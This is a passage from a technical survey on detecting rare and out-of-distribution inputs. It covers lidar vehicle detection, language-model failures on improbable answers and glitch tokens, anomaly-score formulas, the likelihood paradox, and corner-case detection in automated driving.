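Jiang and colleagues' main method estimates density by fitting a normalising flow to the numbers that the detector computes internally for each vehicle. The flow is an invertible function that turns the distribution of these numbers into a simple bell curve. The formula that Le Lan and Dinh also use for rewritten inputs then gives the density at each point, and the vehicles with the lowest density count as the rarest. The researchers chose the detector's internal numbers because flows fitted to raw images in earlier research had given high probabilities to unfamiliar images. This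 choice of representation is again an assumption, but they could check it against the detector's performance, and the detector found a smaller share of the vehicles that the flow rated as rarer.

Another method trains five detectors from different random starting points and looks for vehicles on which they disagree. The detectors can disagree because a vehicle is rare or because it is hard to detect, so the method discards vehicles more than 50 metres away or with too few laser measurements.

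The researchers checked the choices by counting vehicles longer than 7 metres, a known rare group. These made up 2.6% of a random selection and 13.7% of the vehicles on which the five detectors disagreed most. Discarding the distant and barely visible vehicles raised the latter share to 24.6%. Long vehicles made up 30.6% of the density method's selection.

The retrained detectors improved most on these large vehicles. Jiang and colleagues report average precision, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100. A detector retrained with automatic labels alone scored 43.6 on large vehicles. Adding human labels for the selected 3% raised the score by 31%, to about 57. With 6%, the detector matched one trained on human labels for all the recordings, which scored about 60. That fully labelled detector scored 90 on vehicles of ordinary size, so a gap remained.

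One comparison method used the correct labels to pick the vehicles on which the detector had done worst. It favoured difficult vehicles and did not help. This is evidence against Koopman's claim that every mistake reveals a gap in training, at least if filling the gap means adding similar examples. Engineers who collect data by looking for errors may spend most of their labelling budget on vehicles that even people cannot see clearly.

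The line between rare and hard examples is not sharp. Difficulty depends on the equipment, since a better lidar can make a distant car easy to detect. Vehicle length is also a crude measure of rarity. When the researchers selected only the largest vehicles, the detector improved on large vehicles but not on regular ones. Some of the rarest objects the density method found were labelling mistakes, the problem Feldman's theory predicts. Here, people check each object before it enters the training set.

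Companies still search their recordings for useful examples. Laura Major, the head of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional has built a system called Omnitag to find the helpful data automatically. Olson doubts that collecting cases can ever be enough, because there are so many rare situations that cars keep meeting new ones. He argues that cars need to reason about situations they have not seen. Neither company head offered test results showing how well these approaches work.

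### Language models and improbable answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The task, the input and the correct answer can each be rare in that text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) separated the three in *Embers of Autoregression* by using tasks with a single correct answer, where the probability of a text should make no difference.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was asked to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

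One possible explanation is that the model weighs the evidence in the input against how common each word usually is. If the coded letters favour the correct word over another by 20 to 1, but the other word is 100 times as common in that context, the model will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. Stronger evidence would reverse the result, so errors should appear mainly on tasks the model performs unreliably.

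The rarity of the task matters too. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are more than 100 times as common on the internet as those that shift them by 12, though a person can decode either as easily. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message about something not having been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same message as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input had a smaller effect than that of the answer. A check that looks only for unusual inputs would therefore miss some errors that arise because the correct answer is improbable.

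A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But this was partly because the tasks had become too easy. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with the letter i, o1 sorted lists into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. It also still made more errors when the correct answer was improbable, with accuracy on shift ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

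*FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words are rare, finds similar effects. On one group of passive sentences, six models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. When the researchers instead used the probabilities that models gave to the sentences, accuracy fell by a similar amount on passives but hardly changed on causative verbs. Rare words therefore do more damage in some constructions than in others, which suggests that the models don't simply lose their grasp of grammar whenever a word is unfamiliar.

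*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines cases where a model answers a question wrongly even though the correct answer can be found in its internal numbers. Removing the component of these numbers associated with word frequency shifted the models towards rarer words, but recovered the correct answer in at most 5.4% of failures. A preference for common words thus influences which wrong answer a model gives.

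Better instructions can help with rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate prompts that spell out a strategy, and the prompts improved results most on uncommon cipher shifts. The researchers suggest that the prompts remind the model what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, these models could follow the procedure but did not apply it reliably unless told to. McCoy and colleagues also suggest letting the model run a computer program, which decodes a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13.

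The effects have persisted in models newer than those in which researchers first measured them. Their size in the strongest models of late 2026 is less certain, because much of this evidence comes from small open models or from models released in 2024 and early 2025.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts an input embedding mainly when its token occurs. If a token almost never occurs, its embedding stays close to its random starting values, so the model has no useful information about it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens, which make models produce erratic output, to this kind of scarcity. Land and Bartolo searched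 for such under-trained tokens in 2024, in part by asking models to repeat them.

Because of how tokenizers are built, their vocabularies can contain tokens that hardly ever occur. The usual method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear together. One tokenizer builds "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure". That piece stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer almost always merges it into the longer word, so the token is very rare even though the letter sequence is common in the training text.

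In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) write that the problem persists in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. For GPT-6 they cite OpenAI's developer community, which is weaker evidence than a systematic test. They tested open models themselves by asking each one to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its letters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task for 11.9% of its tokens, and the older Llama-3.1-8B failed for 17.2%. These figures overstate the share of under-trained tokens, because a model can also miscount the letters of a well-trained token.

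The repair left the model unchanged and replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, and no normal token began to fail. Because the text stayed the same, this is good evidence that most of these failures came from how the tokenizer had represented it. Shorter pieces probably also make spelling and counting easier, so the repair does not prove that every one of these tokens was under-trained.

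Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler repair, deleting the merge rules that produce the glitch tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, because words like "Infrastructure" depend on the same rules. There are almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, so the overall share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

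## How anomaly detectors work and what they share with corner-case detection

A monitor in a moving car has no correct label to compare with the model's output, so it cannot measure errors directly. An anomaly detector computes a score from the input, or from numbers the model derives from it, and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts most ordinary inputs, such as 95%. They often train the detector on ordinary data alone. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* warns that a detector trained on particular corner cases may find only cases that resemble them.

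### What the detectors compute

A density detector fits a distribution to the training inputs and flags new inputs that have a low density. With a normalising flow, the invertible function that Jiang and colleagues used to find rare vehicles, the score is

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|$$

Here $f$ is the flow and $p_Z$ is the density of a simple bell curve. The second term is the stretching correction from Le Lan and Dinh's formula.

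Distance detectors usually work with features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a class. One common score is the squared distance from the new image's features, $z$, to those of the $k$-th nearest training image:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert^2$$

A large distance means that few training images resemble the new one. The Mahalanobis score summarises each class $c$ by its mean $\mu_c$ and describes how the features spread around the means by a matrix $\Sigma$:

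$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The matrix scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, a deviation of 3 adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 36 for the second.

Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it on ordinary images and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. The anomaly score is the squared difference $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ between the image and its reconstruction. Prediction detectors use the same formula, but $\hat x$ is a forecast of the current video frame based on earlier frames. Both methods treat an image as normal if the network can rebuild or forecast it accurately, which may include a simple image of a kind absent from its training data.

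The remaining scores come from the classifier's own outputs. A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_i(x)$ into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value raises the alarm. The energy score combines the logits differently, and a high value raises the alarm:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

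Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, while energy also depends on their size. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The maximum softmax probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

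With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax detector wrongly accepted an average of 51% of images across six foreign datasets, and the energy detector accepted 33%. The improvement was less clear by AUC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more normal than a random foreign one. The average AUC was 0.909 for the softmax detector and only 0.919 for the energy detector, which scored lower than softmax on two of the six datasets.

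Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the density of the inputs, but ordinary training does not force it to, even if it often does in practice. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, and therefore not the usual training loss.

### One input, two verdicts

Suppose a classifier distinguishes trucks from cars using two features. Trucks cluster around the point (2, 0) and cars around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The logits are $2z_1$ for "truck" and $-2z_1$ for "car", where $z_1$ is the first feature. One detector flags inputs with a maximum softmax probability below 0.85, and the other flags inputs with a squared Mahalanobis distance above 6. Each detector accepts about 95% of ordinary vehicles.

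| Input | Features | Maximum softmax probability | Squared distance to nearest class | Which detector flags it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical truck | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 | Neither |
| Dog | (2, 5) | 0.9997 | 25 | Distance only |
| Vehicle halfway between a car and a truck | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | Softmax only |

The dog differs from the trucks only in the second feature, which the classifier does not use to choose a class. Its energy is −4.0, the same as the typical truck's, so an energy detector would accept it too. The halfway vehicle is familiar enough, but its class is unclear.

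*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Classifier scores measure uncertainty about the label, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. A network that only has to separate trucks from cars may never compute the feature that distinguishes a dog from both. The dog's features would then resemble a truck's, and both detectors would accept it.

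They demonstrated this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUC for dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing. In larger networks, irrelevant features also impaired detection. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed foreign images to identify those combinations. A selection that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

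The families are still related. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes distance and energy scores as stand-ins for density, since an isolated point lies in a sparse region. It also shows that density is the best possible score when foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space. The best detector ranks inputs by the ratio $P_O(x)/P_I(x)$, where $P_I$ is the density of familiar inputs and $P_O$ that of foreign ones. With an even spread, $P_O$ is constant, so the ranking depends only on $P_I$. If foreign inputs cluster somewhere, a detector that uses only $P_I$ may rank them in the wrong order.

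### Foreign images with higher likelihood

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle images, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

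Density is measured here in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in density. The same thing happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with other kinds of density model. Averaging five flows did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

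The effect is not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density. According to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), the AUC for detecting house numbers with a flow trained on CIFAR-10 can fall below 0.1, far worse than guessing. Reversing the detector's scores would fix detection for this pair of datasets but make it fail for others.

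Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, data with mean 0 and variance $v$ have an average log-density of

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\tfrac{v}{2}$$

Foreign data with a variance of 0.8 have a log-density 0.1 higher per coordinate than the training data. Over 3,072 independent coordinates, the difference adds up to about 307, or a factor of $10^{133}$ in density. The researchers also raised the density of real images by making them greyer, which reduces their variance. Their analysis is approximate and covers only flows that stretch space equally everywhere, so it does not explain the results for other models.

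A more general account comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. If $q$ is the distribution of a dataset and $p$ is the model, the average log-density splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]=-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q)$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the dataset, and the entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the dataset is. Say the familiar photographs have a divergence of 10 and an entropy of 100, while the house numbers have a divergence of 40 and an entropy of 50. The averages are −110 and −90, so the house numbers score higher even though the model fits them worse.

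Subtracting the log-density under a second, background model cancels the entropy on average, which helps explain why detectors based on likelihood ratios often do better. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that the ratio is the right score to begin with, and that the original result is not a paradox because probability theory does not require a density to be lower on foreign data.

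Another puzzle is that these models never generate house numbers, despite assigning them high densities. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, attribute this to the small volume that simple images occupy. Suppose one cluster of points is shaped like a flat disc, with a spread of 1 in two directions and $10^{-8}$ in the third. A distant second cluster is shaped like a thread, with a spread of 1 in one direction and $10^{-8}$ in the other two. If the thread receives one millionth of the probability, the density at its centre is 100 times that at the disc's centre, yet only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

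Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine density with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in around the input, and flag the input if either is low. They also cite evidence that flows rely on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. This would explain why images unlike the training data fall in high-density regions.

Even so, *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental cause unresolved. It points out that image complexity cannot explain failures where familiar and foreign images are similarly complex.

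Many recent detectors estimate density from features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by removing noise, on the features of an image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, as the foreign one, the AUC was 0.869. With the roles swapped, it was 0.731. Feature densities can evidently be useful, but these figures do not measure how much switching from pixels to features helped, because the earlier comparison used a different pair of datasets, photographs and house numbers.

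### Adding relevance to prediction error

Bolte and colleagues built their video system to match their definition of a corner case. The system combines the prediction error at each pixel with the kind of object the pixel belongs to and its position in the image.

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or person.
2. An autoencoder forecasts the current frame from earlier ones, and the system computes the error at each pixel.
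3. The system sets the error to zero for every pixel outside the eight classes of mobile object.
4. It multiplies the remaining squared errors by a weight that is 1 at the bottom of the image and 0 at the top, then adds them up.

In a slightly simplified notation, the score for frame $t$ is

$$\epsilon'_t=\sum_{i\in\text{relevant}}e_t(i)^2\left(1-\frac{h_i}{H-1}\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the height of pixel $i$ above the bottom row and $H$ is the number of rows. The weight is a crude substitute for distance, on the assumption that objects lower in the image are closer. In an image with 256 rows, an error at height 20 keeps 92% of its value and one at height 200 keeps 22%. An aircraft adds nothing, provided that the segmentation does not mistake it for a vehicle.

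The researchers trained the forecasting network on two demonstration videos from Cityscapes and tested it on a third. The network made large errors wherever the image contained fine detail, so they blurred both the forecast and the real frame before comparing them. In the example they show, a woman suddenly crossing the road at a bend had the highest score. An oncoming car and a car turning right also stood out. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had no labelled corner cases, so they could not measure how many the system missed or how often it raised false alarms.

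In the last step of the method, the system rescales the scores so that the lowest in a chosen period becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the period is a single recording, even an hour of uneventful driving will contain a frame with a score of 1. That is acceptable for choosing the most interesting frames to store, but a warning system needs a scale fixed in advance.

### Levels from pixel to scenario

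A single detector is unlikely to find every kind of unusual scene, because some are visible in a few pixels and others only over several seconds. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they should be to detect, and suggests detection methods for each level.

| Level | Examples | Suggested detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | Low sun blinding the camera; dead pixels | A network trained to recognise the fault; frame prediction |
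| Domain | A car from continental Europe driving in Britain | A measure of how much the features differ from those of the training domain |
| Object | A bear on a residential street | Confidence scores for each pixel; generative models |
| Scene | A demonstration; a fallen tree in the road | Counting the objects of each class; disagreement between several networks |
| Scenario | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | Frame prediction |

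The suggestions come from reviewing earlier research, not from comparing detectors on the same data. Most of the suggested methods come from anomaly detection or OOD detection, which shows how much the fields share. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) extends the levels from cameras to radar and lidar, and adds a level for corner cases that arise from uncertainty in the method or in the data distribution.

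### Separate detectors for objects and conditions

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* replaces the five levels with two detectors, one for semantic corner cases (unfamiliar objects) and one for covariate corner cases (changed conditions).

The object detector builds on one of two existing segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. For each pixel, the network estimates a positive number $\kappa_k$ for every class $k$, which works roughly like an amount of evidence. With $K$ classes, the uncertainty is

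$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}\kappa_k}$$

With 19 classes and a value of 1 for each, the uncertainty $u$ is 1. If the values add up to 190, $u$ falls to 0.1. A cluster of pixels with high uncertainty forms an unknown object.

The detector for changed conditions averages the network's features over the whole image. It then either measures the distance to the 50th nearest training image or estimates the density of the training features with a Gaussian mixture. The training images came from Cityscapes, which contains only fair weather, and the test images came from elsewhere. The density version had an AUC of 0.998 for Indian roads, 0.999 for a collection of fog, rain, snow and night scenes, and 0.991 for artificial rain.

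Such high figures do not show that the detector finds dangerous conditions, because its AUC was also 0.999 for A2D2, a driving dataset that is the paper's example of a minor domain change. A detector that flags almost every image from another dataset would raise constant alarms after a harmless change of camera.

Artificial fog was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.845. The researchers suspected that light fog matters less, so they tested three strengths. As the fog grew thicker, the AUC rose from 0.678 to 0.985, while Prior2Former's segmentation score fell from 75.8 to 68.5. Detection therefore improved as the fog harmed segmentation more, but three strengths of one kind of fog are weak evidence that the detector would rank different hazards correctly.

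Averaging the networks' uncertainty over the image worked badly. With U3HS, the AUC for Indian roads was 0.095, so the network was usually less uncertain about them than about familiar roads. A score that can pick out a strange object in an image may be useless for judging the whole image.

To test both problems together, the researchers added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. The table gives the average precision for finding obstacles, the share of ordinary pixels that each network flags when it catches 95% of obstacle pixels, and the AUC for detecting the fog.

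| Fog strength | U3HS: precision | U3HS: false alarms | Prior2Former: precision | Prior2Former: false alarms | Fog detector: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.8 | 26.1% | 66.6 | 16.8% | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4% | 67.6 | 16.0% | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8% | 68.2 | 15.3% | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8% | 69.6 | 17.6% | 0.882 |

Prior2Former performed well in fog and even became slightly more precise. For U3HS, however, even the lightest fog raised false alarms from 26% to 45%. At that strength, the fog detector, which uses features from U3HS, was only a little better than guessing, so the system could not reliably warn about fog that was already harming U3HS's performance.

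### Searching for wrong behaviour

DeepTest and DeepXplore, the testing programs by Tian and colleagues and by Pei and colleagues, need no description of normal inputs. They look for a conflict between outputs. If $g$ is a driving model that outputs a steering angle and $T$ is a change such as added fog, DeepTest's check has roughly this form:

$$|g(T(x))-g(x)|\le\tau$$

Suppose the model steers 4 degrees to the left on the original image and 11 degrees to the left on the foggy one. With a tolerance $\tau$ of 5 degrees, the program reports a failure because the angles differ by 7 degrees, regardless of how common such fog is. But the check passes if the model makes the same steering error on both images.

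DeepXplore turns disagreement between models into a quantity that it can increase step by step. For a class $c$ on which all the models agree at first, it picks one model $i$ and searches for an image that raises

$$\sum_{j\ne i}p_j(c\mid x)-\lambda\,p_i(c\mid x)$$

where $p_j(c\mid x)$ is the probability that model $j$ gives to class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search pushes model $i$ away from the others. Unlike training, this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels, within limits that are meant to keep the image realistic. If three models each start with 90% for "car", the search might end with two at 85% and one at 20%.

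*A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes detecting edge cases in existing recordings from generating new ones. DeepTest and DeepXplore generate them, so a failure they find may involve an image that no camera will ever record. Searching existing recordings for unusual ones yields real inputs, but the model may already handle them well. The review also treats anomalies as only a subset of edge cases.

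Some techniques serve both anomaly detection and corner-case detection. Jiang and colleagues used disagreement between five detectors to find rare vehicles worth labelling, while DeepXplore exposes errors by generating inputs that make models disagree. The table compares the approaches.

| | Anomaly and OOD detection | Corner-case detection in driving | Search for wrong behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
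| Methods | Density, distance, reconstruction or prediction, classifier outputs | Largely the same, often combined with segmentation | Altered images, comparison of outputs |
| What a high score means | The input departs from the model of normality | The same, sometimes weighted by relevance | The outputs conflict |
| Targets that overlap | Unknown objects, unfamiliar weather, sensor faults | The same | Weather, lighting and sensor faults that change the output |
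| Does frequency matter? | Yes, through the training data | Usually | No |
| Does relevance to driving matter? | No | Yes for Bolte and colleagues, but often not | Only if testers build it into the check |
| Can it find errors on familiar inputs? | Only if the score happens to react to them | Only if the scene is hard to predict or the network is uncertain | Yes |
| Does it flag unusual inputs that the model handles? | Often | Often | No, if the outputs agree |

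### Danger in familiar scenes

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* includes scenario-level corner cases that are risky but familiar, such as overtaking a cyclist on a road without a cycle lane or meeting an oncoming car in a narrow street. It also describes unfamiliar scenarios that are not dangerous, such as joining a motorway for the first time. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would flag joining the motorway but not overtaking the cyclist.

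Making single-image detectors more accurate cannot solve this, because a single frame of a car behind a cyclist is ordinary. Frame prediction, which the survey recommends for risky scenarios too, uses several frames but has a similar problem. If the training videos contain thousands of cars overtaking cyclists, the network should predict the next one with little error. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* excludes such scenarios from what its detectors cover, because the difficulty lies in how the car should behave.

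A measure of danger has to use information other than how rare a scene is. Bolte and colleagues mention the possibility of measuring distances with lidar and estimating the time to a collision. A car 10 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 5 metres per second would reach the cyclist in two seconds, however often the same scene appears in the training data.

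## Whether anomaly detectors find errors

A detector that scores how unusual an image looks might find most of a model's errors if the model fails mainly on unusual images. Engineers can check this by running the model on labelled test images, marking each output as right or wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones the detector flags. Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has instead tested whether a detector can tell images in one dataset from those in another.

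### The scope of a model

A formal version of the direct test comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct output. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An input outside $D_f$ is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect error monitor rejects exactly these inputs. A perfect OOD detector instead rejects exactly the inputs outside $D_{\text{ID}}$, the set of inputs that come from the training distribution. Training a larger network on the same images changes $D_f$ but not $D_{\text{ID}}$.

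The two sets can differ in two ways. The model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, like the heavy snow on an unlit road in the earlier table. A perfect OOD detector rejects this input and discards a good output, so the system is available less often. The model may also mishandle a familiar input, which a perfect OOD detector accepts, so the error reaches the rest of the system.

The boundary of $D_{\text{ID}}$ is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step and measured the accuracy of a network trained on unbrightened images. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those accuracies, show how well a perfect OOD detector would find errors if half the test images were originals and half were brightened.

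| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Recall of errors | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

The definition of OOD doesn't settle whether images at factor 2 belong to the training distribution. If they count as OOD, the perfect detector discards about four correct outputs for every wrong one. If they don't, it accepts a group of images on which the network makes three times as many errors as usual.

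Guérin and colleagues mention a clearer definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Because this definition applies to sets and not single images, engineers could use it to detect that a dirty lens has made a camera's images worse over the past week, but not to decide whether the car should trust the current frame.

### A perfect detector in 54 tests

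Guérin and colleagues tested how much the mismatches matter by pairing each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine OOD datasets. Three of the nine contained novel classes, three contained the familiar images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial changes. They tested each of the 27 pairs with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 tests.

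They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected all the foreign or altered images and accepted the rest. They could do this because they knew which dataset each image came from. In the 18 tests with novel classes, the detector's median recall of errors was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of them. Its recall was lower still for altered images and adversarial changes. Its precision was 1 for novel classes, because a classifier is always wrong about an image that belongs to none of its classes, but much lower for the other kinds of OOD image.

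They then compared six real monitors in all 54 tests. The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the task was to find OOD images or errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the feature values that occur in the training data and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It had the highest recall of errors, but its recall of OOD images did not stand out. ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing a score, also showed a clearer benefit for finding errors than for finding OOD images. A team that chooses a monitor by its OOD results may therefore miss the one that is best at finding errors.

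Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the model gets wrong. In the same experiments, one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had features far from the rest of their class, which stretched the boxes. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68.

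### How the test mix sets the result

The result for novel classes depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. A perfect novelty detector catches every error on novel inputs and none on familiar ones, so its recall is the share of errors that fall on novel inputs. The earlier formula for rare inputs gives this share when the error rate on novel inputs is set to 1.

If a classifier is 95% accurate on familiar inputs and wrong on every novel one, the share of its errors that a perfect novelty detector catches depends on how common novel inputs are. If half the inputs are novel, the detector catches about 95% of the errors. If 1% are novel, the classifier makes 100 errors on novel inputs and 495 on familiar ones for every 10,000 inputs, so the detector catches 100 of 595 errors, or about 17%.

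Guérin and colleagues don't state how many familiar and novel images each test contained, but a rough check is possible. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) lists test accuracies between 73% and 93% for networks from the same source. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, the formula gives recalls between 79% and 93%, with a median of about 90% over the 18 tests, which fits the published result. If only 1% of the images had been novel, the perfect detector would have caught between 4% and 13% of the errors.

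In use, a perfect novelty detector may therefore have a much lower recall than the median of just below 0.93, because novel objects are usually scarce. But the formula can also give a high recall. If the classifier is 99.9% accurate on familiar inputs and 1% of inputs are novel, a perfect detector catches 91% of the errors. Before relying on a novelty detector, a team needs to estimate the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs and the share of inputs that are novel. The Good–Turing method gives a starting point for estimating that share.

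### How simple confidence scores fared

A classifier's maximum softmax probability is an obvious alternative to the specialised detectors, since it needs no extra computation. Two large comparisons tested it in 2022 and 2023.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from four research fields that had rarely been compared with each other. They scored each method by sorting the outputs from most to least confident and averaging the error rate among the accepted outputs over all possible thresholds. Suppose a classifier gives four outputs, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the average is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. This score also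 rewards a method that makes the classifier more accurate, which an AUC for finding errors would not.

The table gives some of the results for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. It was trained on CIFAR-100. The scores are in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
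| Ordinary test images | 14 | 21 |
| Familiar classes, unfamiliar subclasses | 70 | 158 |
| Familiar images with noise, blur and similar faults | 69 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The distance detector did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. The rows for new classes leave out the classifier's errors on familiar images, so they test the detector on the task it was designed for. Across all the datasets, no published method beat the softmax scores over a realistic range of failures. Methods designed for OOD detection tended to do best only when the new images came from a completely different context.

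Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding errors had made the softmax score less effective. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, probabilities of 0.99999999 and 0.9999999999 both become exactly 1, so the score cannot rank them. Very accurate networks produce many such values. When they switched to 64-bit arithmetic, the AUC for finding the transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.859 to 0.949. Earlier studies that used the 32-bit score with such networks may therefore have made the specialised detectors look better than they were.

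The second comparison dealt with faults in the test images. Foreign datasets often differ from the training data in photographic style, and some contain familiar classes by mistake. For example, one collection included "pastry dough" as a foreign class although the classifier already had a class for dough. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, selected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes come from, and removed ambiguous classes by hand. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks.

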